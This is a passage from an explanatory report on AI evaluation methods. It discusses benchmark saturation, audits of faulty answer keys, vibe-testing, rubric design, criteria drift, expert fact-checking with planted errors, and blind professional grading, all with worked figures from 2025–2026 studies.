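*SE* is the standard error of the difference, and *S* is close to 1 when the five scores are bunched together. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation, an *S* of at least 0.7, in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. In 14 of those, *S* was at least 0.9.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, they treated a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. For a test with 400 questions on which the best model scores 96% and the fifth best 93%, their method gives an *S* of 0.84 (high saturation), while using all 400 questions gives 0.03 (low). When they recalculated their own data using the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. Their results are therefore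 better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated. The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a test that models have mastered from one on which they are all stuck.

Age and size were the factors most consistently related to saturation. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this difference was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, which partly follows from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Requiring written answers instead of multiple choice made no visible difference. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, too few to show that secrecy is useless. Benchmarks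 curated by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced ones were also older.

### Re-grading six physics benchmarks

Low scores can also hide saturation. Leading models scored poorly on several physics benchmarks in 2026, while physicists who used them reported strong abilities. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had faculty members and graduate researchers find out why. These are the results for GPT-5.6-Sol:

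| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after | Questions reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | Those the model failed |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | Those the model failed |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | Those the model failed |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | Those the model failed |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | All |
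| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 56 of the 70 |

On the first four benchmarks, the reviewers examined 250 answers that the original scoring had rejected. They blamed the question or the reference answer for 143 of the rejections, the scoring program for 95, and the model for only 12. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6), although this equals the reference answer, √6*P*/18. In HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, one reference answer was −√2 for a ratio that cannot be negative.

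Removing faulty questions is enough to explain the whole rise on HLE-Physics. Ansari and colleagues removed 86 questions as faulty, and the model had failed all of them. The original score of 47.3% corresponds to about 95 right answers out of 202, and 95 out of the remaining 116 is 82%. The result therefore depends on whether the removed questions really were faulty. Across the four benchmarks, 196 questions each had two reviewers, who disagreed about 56 of them, and a third review settled each case. Only 22 of these disagreements were about whether the error was the model's. But the reviewers could see the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, which may have made them more likely to agree.

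CMT-Benchmark, a set of problems about the theory of solids and liquids, gives better evidence. Experts reviewed all 50 questions, whether or not the model had passed them, and outlined their own approach before reading the reference solution. They repaired 29 questions and removed one. The score rose by 26 points, even though the grading method stayed the same. The main weakness is that each question had a single reviewer, who was allowed to use AI tools.

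The official answers to CritPt, a set of research-level problems, are secret, so the reviewers worked out their own. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against these answers on the 56 reviewed problems, even before anyone repaired the wording. Leaving out the other 14 problems can't explain much of the increase over the original result, because even if every right answer in that result had been among the 56, the score on them would have been only 40%. Ansari and colleagues also cite a separate correction by Anthropic, on which a different model scored 88.4%.

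### Why checking only the failures misleads

On the first four physics benchmarks, nobody reviewed the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had passed, so the review could correct only errors that hurt the model. If the model and the key made the same mistake, the model kept marks that it should have lost. Reviewing one model's failures may also favour that model over others. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol was last of three leading models before the audit and first after it, although much of that change came from replacing a bad scoring program.

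Medical testing has the same problem, known as discrepant resolution. Guidance from the FDA, the US medicines and devices regulator, gives an example in which a new test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211 of 220 people. A definitive test shows that the new test was right in eight of the nine disagreements. Someone who checked only the disagreements and assumed the agreements were all correct would conclude that the new test was right 219 times, or 99.5%. But in seven of the agreements both tests were wrong, so the new test was right only 212 times, or 96.4%. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate accuracy from the disagreements alone, and advises checking at least some of the agreements too.

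The same remedy works for an answer key. Suppose a model matches the key on 800 of 1,000 questions. Experts review all 200 misses and find that the model was right on 120 of them. They also review 100 random matches and find five on which the model and the key are both wrong, which suggests about 40 among all 800. The corrected score is 800 + 120 − 40 = 880, or 88%. Reviewing only the misses would have given 92%. Because the sample of matches is small, the true figure could be from about 83% to 90%.

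*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark with 380 multiple-choice questions, used a simpler audit of both kinds. Experts reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that all 21 models had answered correctly. This can expose bad questions at both extremes, but the result can't be extrapolated to the whole test because the 20 easy questions are not a random sample of the questions the models passed.

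### An audit procedure

An evaluator who suspects a key can combine these methods:

1. Run several strong models from different developers, and list the questions on which they agree with one another but not with the key. Add questions that weak models pass more often than strong ones, and a random sample of all the rest.
2. Mix the questions together and give each to at least two experts. They should answer it, or write down what a correct answer must do, before they see the key, the models' answers or the reason for its selection. They then judge the answers without knowing which is the key's, and a third expert settles disagreements.
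3. Decide whether the fault lies in the question, the reference answer, the scoring program or the models. For code, check also whether the tests would accept a wrong solution.
4. Repair faulty questions where possible and remove the others. Have someone else check each repair.
5. Re-score every model on the same corrected questions with the same rule, and publish the old scores alongside the new ones.

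The first step saves a lot of reading. Truong and colleagues flagged questions on which models' results did not fit their overall ability, and across nine benchmarks experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions. Models can share errors, so their agreement is only a reason to check a question. In an experiment with ImageNet photographs, Guo (2026) found in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that 61% of the images that all 66 image-recognition models got wrong had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. But those images had only about a fifth of all the wrong labels, so the random sample is also needed.

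Repairing a question is better than removing it, because removal can change the test's subject matter and difficulty. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) recommends comparing the original and repaired versions of the same questions and re-testing all the models. The repairs also need checking. In the same paper, language models rewrote flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and an automatic checker found new flaws in 56 to 68% of the rewritten questions.

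If the top models still score about the same on the corrected test, the evaluator needs harder questions. Evaluators often get them by keeping only the questions that current models fail, but this also keeps questions whose answer key is wrong. In Guo's experiment, only 11% of the images that every model failed were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what a benchmark builder would want.

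## Choosing tasks and criteria when the work is new

People who want a model for work that no benchmark covers usually start by trying a few models on that work and comparing the outputs. Many users call this "vibe-testing".

### How people try out models

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, April 2026) reports a survey of 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical. 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had come across a model that felt much better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested. The most common methods were trying tasks from their own work (74%) and comparing the outputs of different models (65%). Only 39% ran the same prompt again to see whether the answer changed, and about half made up their prompts as they went along. When asked what mattered most in an answer, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their own way of working.

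A few improvised prompts, each run once, can't show which of two similarly good models is better. In ten comparisons between equally good models, one of them will win at least seven about a third of the time.

Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites, aiming for variety rather than a representative sample. They used language models to pick out the individual tests and checked the results by hand. Based on the survey and this collection, they define vibe-testing as the practice of adapting both what one tests and how one judges it. For example, a user decides how much background to give and how vague to be, and then whether a clear explanation matters more than a short one. Two people can therefore run the same prompt, read the same answers and reasonably prefer different models.

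To measure how much these choices matter, Itzhak and colleagues took 100 short Python problems from MBPP+, a coding benchmark, and invented four users with different levels of experience. A language model rewrote each problem as each user might have asked it. One problem is to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. In the beginner's version, the user knows only basic Python, wants to copy the code into a notebook piece by piece, and asks for a plain explanation before each piece.

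Judge models then compared the answers of GPT-5.1 with those of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, from the user's point of view. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won outright. Otherwise the judges compared the answers on seven criteria, such as clarity and fit with the user's work, weighted for that user. GPT-5.1's win rates for two of the users were:

| Prompts | Judged for the beginner | Judged for the advanced developer |
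|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Reworded neutrally | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Rewritten for that user | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The judges applied the beginner's criteria to all three sets of prompts, so the rise from 0.03 to 0.77 comes from changing the prompts. The first row shows the effect of changing the criteria. On the same original prompts, GPT-5.1 almost always loses under the beginner's criteria and almost always wins under the developer's. By default, GPT-5.1 tends to give a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B writes more like a tutor. When the beginner asks for explanations, GPT-5.1 gives them too. The benchmark's own tests would barely have distinguished the two models. When Itzhak and colleagues counted every problem that both models solved as a tie, about 94% of the original problems were ties.

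No beginners took part, so the experiment can show that the winner depends on the prompts and criteria, but not which model beginners would prefer. As a check, six graduate students judged a sample of the comparisons. On the original prompts, they agreed with each other 94% of the time and with the judge models 89% of the time. On the rewritten prompts, these figures fell to 40% and 50%. This is weak evidence against the judge models, because the sample had only eight rewritten prompts and the students found the long answers exhausting and sometimes skimmed them, but it means the 0.77 has no support from human judgments.

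The result also depends on which models judge and which one rewrites the prompts. When Itzhak and colleagues excluded judges that were also competitors, GPT-5.1's win rate on the developer's rewritten prompts fell from 0.58 to 0.40. When a different model rewrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 was not among the judges, its win rate for the beginner rose from 0.04 to only 0.40. Rewriting the prompts therefore still seems to have a large effect, but it is much less certain that GPT-5.1 becomes the better choice for a beginner.

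A company can test models with the people who will use them instead of with simulated users. It can collect requests from their recent work, in their own words and including some awkward ones, and run each model on all of them. The same people can then judge the answers without knowing which model wrote which.

### Scores that miss the point of the task

The judges also need criteria, and those that a program can check can miss much of what a task asks for. IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions, uses such criteria. One item asks for a story that is told from a man's perspective, includes some conversation, and uses the letter "i" no more than twice. The scoring program only counts the letter "i", so a one-letter answer passes.

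Zhou and Shbita tested a trivial program that prints the same text, such as "AAA", whatever the instruction. It scored 17.55 on IFEval, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model. Anyone who designs a scoring rule can easily repeat this test, and any points the fixed text earns are for something other than doing the task. Zhou and Shbita also cite Dong and colleagues, who found that reordering or rephrasing the instructions can cut a model's IFEval score by up to 61.8%. Although that is the worst case, it is a good reason to test a model on several people's phrasing of the same request.

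Combining good criteria into one score can also hide an important change in one of them. Zhou and Shbita had models turn written descriptions into sequence diagrams, which show who sends what to whom and in what order. Two judge models scored each diagram on several criteria, including syntax, logic and completeness, and the combined score weighted them equally. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the logic scores of two small models, from 67.7 to 80.6 for Llama 3.1 and from 58.9 to 73.9 for Granite 3.3, but their combined scores fell. Zhou and Shbita suggest that the diagrams may have become more logical but less complete.

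Someone who saw only the combined score would have dropped the examples, even though they were worth keeping for anyone who mainly needed the logic to be right and could add a missing step by hand. Zhou and Shbita recommend reporting the criteria separately, using a program to check whether the diagram's syntax is valid, and having the judges assess only what a program can't.

### Building a rubric

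The shop owner who wants diagrams of how orders move from the website to the warehouse could build a rubric as follows:

1. Collect 20 or 30 diagrams from all the models under consideration, and hide which model drew which.
2. Read them and write down every fault in plain words.
3. Group similar faults, and turn each group into a separate criterion that a diagram either meets or doesn't. "Confusing" might become "does not name who does each step" and "does not fit on one page".
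4. Have two people apply the criteria separately to the same diagrams, and compare their verdicts on each criterion.
5. Reword or split the criteria on which they disagree, and try again on new diagrams.

The first step should include diagrams from every model because different models have different typical faults. If the owner reads only version A's diagrams, the rubric will list A's faults and may miss B's, which gives B an unfair advantage. The last step needs new diagrams because the two people have already discussed the old ones and will probably agree on them even if the wording has not improved.

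Agreement can look high by chance. If two people each randomly pass 90% of the diagrams on some criterion, they will agree on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The trial should therefore include plenty of diagrams that fail.

Benchmark builders follow a longer version of this procedure. *DRACO* (2026), from the AI search company Perplexity, has 100 research tasks, each with its own rubric. One expert drafted each rubric with a language model's help, which typically took 45 to 60 minutes, and a second expert proposed changes. If Perplexity's own research system then scored above 90%, the rubric went back to the first expert, which happened for about 45% of the tasks. Two more people gave a final review and sent back about 10%. The finished rubrics average 39 criteria, about half of them on whether particular facts are correct.

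The 90% rule makes sense for a benchmark, which has to leave room for better systems, but the shop owner doesn't need it. If both models' diagrams meet every criterion that matters, the owner can choose the cheaper model.

A separate rubric for each task can be very specific, but scores on different tasks then measure different things. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead apply the same 101 items to reports on 50 tasks. They drew on 80 existing standards for writing and assessing reports, reduced them to seven dimensions, and broke most of these down into items that a judge can check. Some items cover whether a required part is present, and others cover how well the model has done it. A general rubric can't list the facts that a particular report should contain, so experts also wrote checkable statements for each task. The shop owner could do the same on a small scale, with one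 rubric for all diagrams and a short list of the steps that each diagram must show.

Narrow criteria seem to be easier to apply than broad ones. In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues first had a language model score research reports from 1 to 5 on broad criteria, and it matched human judgment less than half the time. They then split the criteria into checklists and narrower questions, and used two models as judges. Agreement with people rose to between 82% and 100%, depending on the criterion. Because they changed several things at once, the narrower criteria may not explain all of the improvement.

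A judge model may not apply a criterion even when the criterion is precise. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reversing a criterion's meaning reversed the model's verdict in only 16.8% of cases in one set of answers and 32.2% in another.

### A small rubric with weights

Suppose the owner has six criteria and judges two diagrams with them. The last criterion describes a fault, so its weight is negative.

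| Criterion | Weight | Diagram 1 | Diagram 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows payment, packing and dispatch in the right order | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows what happens if the payment fails | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows what happens if the item is out of stock | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Names who does each step | 5 | Yes | No |
| Fits on one page | 3 | Yes | No |
| Includes a step that the shop does not have | −10 | Yes | No |

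*DRACO* adds up the weights of all the criteria with a "yes" and divides by the total of the positive weights. A negative result counts as zero:

$$\text{score}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{yes}} w_i}{\sum_{i} \max(0,w_i)}\right)$$

The positive weights add up to 30. Diagram 1 earns all 30 points and loses 10, so it scores 20/30, or 67%. Diagram 2 earns 22 points and loses none, so it scores 73%.

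The order reverses without the weights. Diagram 1 has the desired result on five of the six criteria (83%), and diagram 2 on four (67%). *DRACO* also reports this unweighted rate because it depends less on opinions about the weights. But this rate counts an invented step and a second page equally.

In this example, diagram 2 wins if the penalty for an invented step is more than 8 points, and diagram 1 wins if it is less. The right penalty is a matter of judgment and depends on how the diagram will be used. If new staff will follow it, an invented step could hold up orders, and 10 points may be too few. If the owner will edit it first, a smaller penalty may be enough, since deleting a box takes a few seconds. The owner should set the penalty before finding out which model drew which diagram, because it is easy to adjust a weight until the favourite wins.

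Some faults are so serious that nothing else should make up for them. *DRACO* deducts up to 500 points for dangerous medical advice, while no single criterion earns more than 20. Rejecting any output with such a fault is simpler and has much the same effect.

### Why criteria change as people read

People often can't say what they want until they have seen some outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this "criteria drift". They watched nine practitioners grade a model's attempts to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading.

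Practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of faults, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most entries were proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and had to decide whether a name taken from a hashtag should count. Several went back to change earlier grades. One gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with previous grades, despite believing that the output was fine.

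In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people with experience of automated scoring use a model to score texts such as CVs and essays. These participants also discovered their criteria gradually, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. In response, Chopra and colleagues built Attune, a tool that first compares the texts with one another and drafts criteria from the differences. The user can then correct the criteria.

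Changing a criterion does not always improve it. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who judged chatbot answers over two rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. They often confused one criterion with another and tended to trust answers with many sources, whether or not the sources were genuine or relevant.

Changing "all proper nouns" to "most" could be an improvement or a mistake, depending on how the list will be used. If a person will read it, a few stray words do no harm, and the first version was too strict. If it feeds a database, every stray word becomes a false entry, and the graders loosened the criterion only because they got used to the model's output. A sensible rule is to change a criterion only when someone can point to an output that the old wording misjudged and explain why, based on how people will use the output.

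### Keeping earlier scores comparable

If the owner revises the rubric between scoring version A's diagrams in March and version B's in June, a higher score for B could be due to better diagrams or an easier rubric. The surest remedy is to keep A's diagrams and judge them again alongside B's, using the same rubric and hiding the version names. The owner can then make a paired comparison, as on a test with an answer key.

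This takes less work if the owner has saved the verdict on every criterion as well as the totals. Changing a weight then only requires recalculating the totals. If a criterion is reworded or added, someone has to look at the old diagrams again, but only to judge that criterion. The owner should also number each version of the rubric and record the number beside every score.

Scores can shift even when the rubric stays the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round had six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. The human-written idea was the same both times, though the researchers didn't know it would return. For the second round, a system tuned to the researchers' first ratings generated the AI ideas. The AI ideas' average rating rose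 by 0.29 points out of 10, but the rating of the unchanged human-written idea rose by 0.44. After subtracting each researcher's own change on that idea, the gain for the AI ideas disappeared (−0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45).

The rise of 0.44 could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the study doesn't prove that the researchers became more generous. But it does show how easily someone could have mistaken 0.29 for progress. Zhang, Wang and Chen recommend including repeated items in every round. One repeated item per person gives a very rough correction. They estimate that a single researcher's rating of the same idea would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the change was real. The shop owner would do better to include five or ten old diagrams in each new batch.

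The same method works when the judge is a model, which its developer may update without notice. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the judge model rescore, at regular intervals, a fixed set of outputs that people have already scored. The outputs and the human scores never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones means the judge has changed. In Li's test with a real change of judge version, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. Many companies instead run a standard significance test after every new result. That approach raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

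## Having experts judge answers that have no key

Even with a rubric, someone has to decide whether a claim in a specialised report is true, and evaluators usually ask an expert. Two experts can agree because they overlooked the same mistake, though evaluators often take agreement as a sign that both are right. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report that in their pilot work, a second expert from a slightly different speciality often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. They therefore measured accuracy directly, by hiding claims with known answers among those the experts had to judge.

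### Known-answer checks

The study used research reports that AI systems wrote by searching the web and combining many sources. The judges were PhD students in fields such as control theory, education and public health. Each wrote six research questions on a subject in which they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. Three AI systems answered the questions, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking, one from each system. At three reports per person, the 15 reports in the test set represent only five experts.

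The experts judged about 40 claims from each report. Huang and colleagues favoured claims that mattered to the report's argument and claims that an automatic checker had doubted. About a quarter of the items were known-answer checks, and the experts knew that their full pay depended on passing some hidden tests. There were two kinds:

- **Planted errors (120 items).** The researchers took a real sentence from a report and made it wrong. In one they swapped the authors of two studies. In another, "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells became one in every 300. Such checks need little expertise to make, because the researchers only have to confirm that their change introduced an error.
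- **Supported claims (23 items).** The researchers picked narrow claims with a citation, such as a single statistic. A language model checked that the cited source supported the claim, and then a person confirmed it.

Working alone, the experts judged only 87 of the 143 items correctly, or 60.8%. After the researchers revealed these items and explained how they had made them, the experts agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers.

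### What the 60.8% means

Because 120 of the 143 checks were of planted errors, someone who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 84% and been useless as a checker, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well the experts did. At most 23 of their 56 mistakes can have been false alarms, because only 23 checks were of supported claims. The experts must have missed between 33 and 56 of the planted errors, which puts their recall between 53% and 73%. That is poor for specialists who were working in their own fields and had money at stake.

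The 60.8% score on the checks can't be carried over to ordinary claims, because far fewer of those were wrong. Without the planted errors, 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. Two experts could both score about 60.8% on the checks and still differ widely on such claims. One who found 53% of errors and accepted every supported claim would judge about 87% of them correctly, while one who found 73% of errors but rejected every supported claim would judge only 20% correctly.

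Anyone who copies the method should therefore report recall and the false-alarm rate separately, and include many supported claims. With only 23, an expert who raised no false alarms could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 12%.

### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues then had the experts rule on disputes instead of judging each claim from scratch. They call the procedure audit-then-score:

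1. Experts label every claim. These labels form the first version of the answer key.
2. A model, the challenger, judges the same claims and gives its evidence.
3. Wherever the challenger disagrees with the key, an auditor compares the reasons on both sides. The auditor changes the label only if the challenger's case is stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the key.
5. The challenger's verdicts receive a score against the new version, so a model gets credit for being right where the old key was wrong.

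After the first round of solo work, the same experts acted as auditors for three rounds, with a stronger challenger each time. They did not know how good the challengers were.

| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
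| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are better as auditors than as one-shot labellers. The table alone can't establish this, because the challengers improved from round to round, the experts kept returning to the same claims, and no comparison group spent the extra time re-reading the claims without a model.

In the first audit round, the challenger alone was right on 104 of the 143 checks (73%). The experts were right on 87 before the audit and 115 after it. They had initially disagreed with the challenger on 63 checks. The challenger was right in 40 of these, and the experts accepted its verdict in 32. The experts were right in the other 23 and kept their own verdict in 19. They therefore ruled correctly on 51 of the 63 disputes and ended with 11 more right answers than if they had always sided with the model.

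The experts and the challenger were both wrong on another 16 checks. These errors caused no dispute, and the experts corrected none of them in that round. A later challenger can reopen such a claim only if it avoids the same mistake.

After the last round, 13 checks were still wrong. Even if all 13 were missed errors, the experts had caught 107 of the 120 planted errors, or 89%, compared with at most 73% when they worked alone. So the whole procedure improved recall. It may have reduced false alarms less, since the 13 mistakes could include false alarms on more than half of the supported claims.

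Some of the benefit comes from comparing two sets of evidence, whoever does the comparing. When Huang and colleagues had models audit one another, the result was more accurate than the audited model alone in every pairing.

The full benchmark has 944 claims, including a separate set that the researchers labelled themselves, and took more than 400 hours of expert time, or about 25 minutes per claim. Judging the test claims unaided took about two thirds of the time spent on them, and the three audit rounds took the rest. Huang and colleagues calculated that the final accuracy would have been 89.5% if the experts had ruled on a random three quarters of the disputes in each round, and 76.2% if they had ruled on a random quarter.

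### The automated checker

DeepFact-Eval, the challenger in the last two rounds, is also meant for use without an expert. It reads the whole report to interpret the claim, then searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It then questions each document about details the summary left out, and repeats the search if there still isn't enough evidence.

It matched the final labels on 83.4% of claims when it ran on GPT-4.1 and 87.2% when it ran on GPT-5. The best earlier research agent reached 69.1%, and the best conventional fact-checker reached 58.5%. About 59% of the test claims were supported, so the conventional fact-checker did no better than approving every claim would have.

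The published results imply that DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 caught a little over three quarters of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 12% of the supported ones. The best earlier agent, GPT-Researcher, approved nearly all the supported claims but caught fewer than a third of the unsupported ones. DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but also lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

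The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval, because the experts had changed some of the labels in response to its evidence. Results on other datasets are somewhat reassuring. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims labelled by others, DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the labels. Huang and colleagues raise this to an estimated 94.7% after reviewing the disagreements, but they assume that every agreement was correct. The same one-sided correction inflated scores on the physics benchmarks.

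### Blind comparison by professionals

A slide deck or a sales forecast is hard to judge claim by claim. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, instead had professionals choose the better of two pieces of work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts graded a subset of 220. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the work a professional produced in response. The task writers had 14 years of experience on average, and a typical task took about seven hours to complete.

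Graders from the same occupation saw the request, the files and the unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces and explained their choices. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. In the first results, from autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. Those models are now old, but the data on the graders are still useful.

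Two graders agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. Two people who each picked the human's work 60% of the time would agree 52% of the time by chance. If one piece of work is always truly better and graders make mistakes independently, 71% agreement means each grader picks the better one about 82% of the time. A majority of three would then be right about 92% of the time. One grader's preference is therefore weak evidence about a single piece of work, although an average over 1,980 comparisons can be precise.

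The comparison was also less blind than intended. OpenAI removed model names from the files but didn't change the style. Its own models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A grader with a strong opinion about AI could have used these clues to favor or mark down a model.

A win rate doesn't show how bad the losses are, so two models with the same win rate could differ greatly in how often they make a dangerous mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review tasks on which GPT-5 had lost. These experts rated about 29% of the losing work as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that would have been harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. They rated nearly half as acceptable but weaker than the human's work. In the remaining 23%, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred the model's version.

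A model's work can also win and still be wrong, because the human's version may be poor too. A single preference reflects both substance and appearance without separating them. Claude did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. Telling GPT-5 to check its work, mostly the formatting, and making some technical changes raised its win rate by five points.

The requests were also unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. A company whose staff write brief requests should expect a lower win rate than the benchmark's.

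A grader needed 109 minutes on average to assess a task for the first time, compared with 404 minutes for a professional to do it. Reviewing the model's work and redoing the task whenever the model loses therefore saves time only if the model wins more than about 27% of the time (109/404). At GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the average time per task falls from 404 minutes to about 360. This calculation assumes that the reviewer always recognises bad work, which is doubtful because graders disagreed with each other.

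Professional graders are expensive, which encourages people to replace them. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses GDPval tasks but has a language model compare the work. Three candidate judge models agreed with one another on 72 to 77% of pairs. This is similar to the agreement between human graders, but it doesn't show that the models would agree with the humans.

### Questions that nobody had answered

A professional had already done every task in GDPval, whereas the 500 questions that Nie and colleagues collected from Stack Exchange had gone unanswered for at least two years. Automated validators screened the models' attempts and passed at least one answer to 144 of the questions. By 22 September 2025, people who knew the subject, including some who had asked the questions, had checked answers to 91 questions and found correct ones for ten, six of them in mathematics. A common fault was a reference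 to a source that does not exist, which the validators had not detected.

This left 53 questions whose answers nobody had confirmed or refuted. Depending on how many of those are right, the screen found correct answers to between 10 and 63 of the 144 questions, or 7% to 44%. The 11% found so far may be too low because, as Nie and colleagues point out, it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right.

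The screen may also have rejected correct answers. On the surrogate questions, which have known answers, the version that Nie and colleagues used rejected about two thirds of the correct answers. They also had people review all 100 answers that four models gave to 25 of the unsolved questions. The screen rejected 97 of them, and all 97 were wrong. But only one of the 100 answers was correct, so this small test can't show how often the screen rejects a correct answer.

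### Refereeing new proofs

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses research problems whose solutions their authors know but have not published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released the first batch of ten questions in *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted for a short time while anyone could try them. These answers could not serve as an ordinary answer key, because a proof can be valid without resembling the author's. Harvard University reports that the organisers found some submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet and sometimes couldn't tell how much of the work the AI had done by itself.

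For the second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems and recruited 30 specialists, three for each problem. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June 2026. They did not know which system had written which solution, and at least two of them reported on each. The editors then gave a single verdict:

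| Verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 |
| Minor revisions | 12 |
| Major revisions | 3 |
| Reject | 19 |

The first two verdicts count as a pass, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems. One system passed on six problems and produced nothing on a seventh because of a technical fault. The organisers think it would probably have passed that one too, so Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as six or seven out of ten.

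A revision was minor if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix the gap and did not need to see the correction. Otherwise it was major. Correctness also counted for more than scholarship. Some solutions to the second problem passed even though they copied the argument of an earlier paper, down to its labels, without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected them.

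Several wrong solutions would have fooled a less specialised reader. The referees often found solutions that worked out routine steps in detail but covered the hardest step with a vague sentence or an irrelevant citation. One solution to the fourth problem quoted a theorem that was essentially the result to be proved, and attributed it to a paper that contains no such theorem. A solution to the fifth problem treated a published result as holding everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere". The organisers note that a non-expert would have had trouble pinpointing this error.

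Sometimes even the specialists could not settle a point. One solution to the eighth problem depended on a claim wrongly described as already proved. The referees spent a long time on it and decided the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. The editors rejected the solution. A computer-checked proof would have avoided the question, but all the systems wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

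### Costs and remaining errors

The three arrangements judge very different things, from one sentence to a proof of several pages, so their costs are only roughly comparable:

| Arrangement | Expert time | Errors most likely to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling on disputed claims (*DeepFact*) | About 25 minutes per claim over all rounds | Mistakes that the expert and the model both make |
| Blind comparison (GDPval) | 109 minutes for a first review | Faults in the preferred work, or in both versions |
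| Refereeing whole answers (First Proof) | About a day and a half per solution | Gaps that every referee overlooks |

The last figure assumes that all 30 referees worked for both days. By comparison, running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all ten problems cost $117. The seventh problem's authors found their answer in only a few hours, less than the average refereeing time, while the sixth problem's authors worked on theirs for four or five months.

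Screening answers with a model first, as Nie and colleagues did, saves expert time, but the experts never see the correct answers that the screen rejects. Having experts rule on disputes has a similar weakness, because they recheck only the claims that a model flags. The remedy, as with an answer key, is to check a random sample of the undisputed claims as well.

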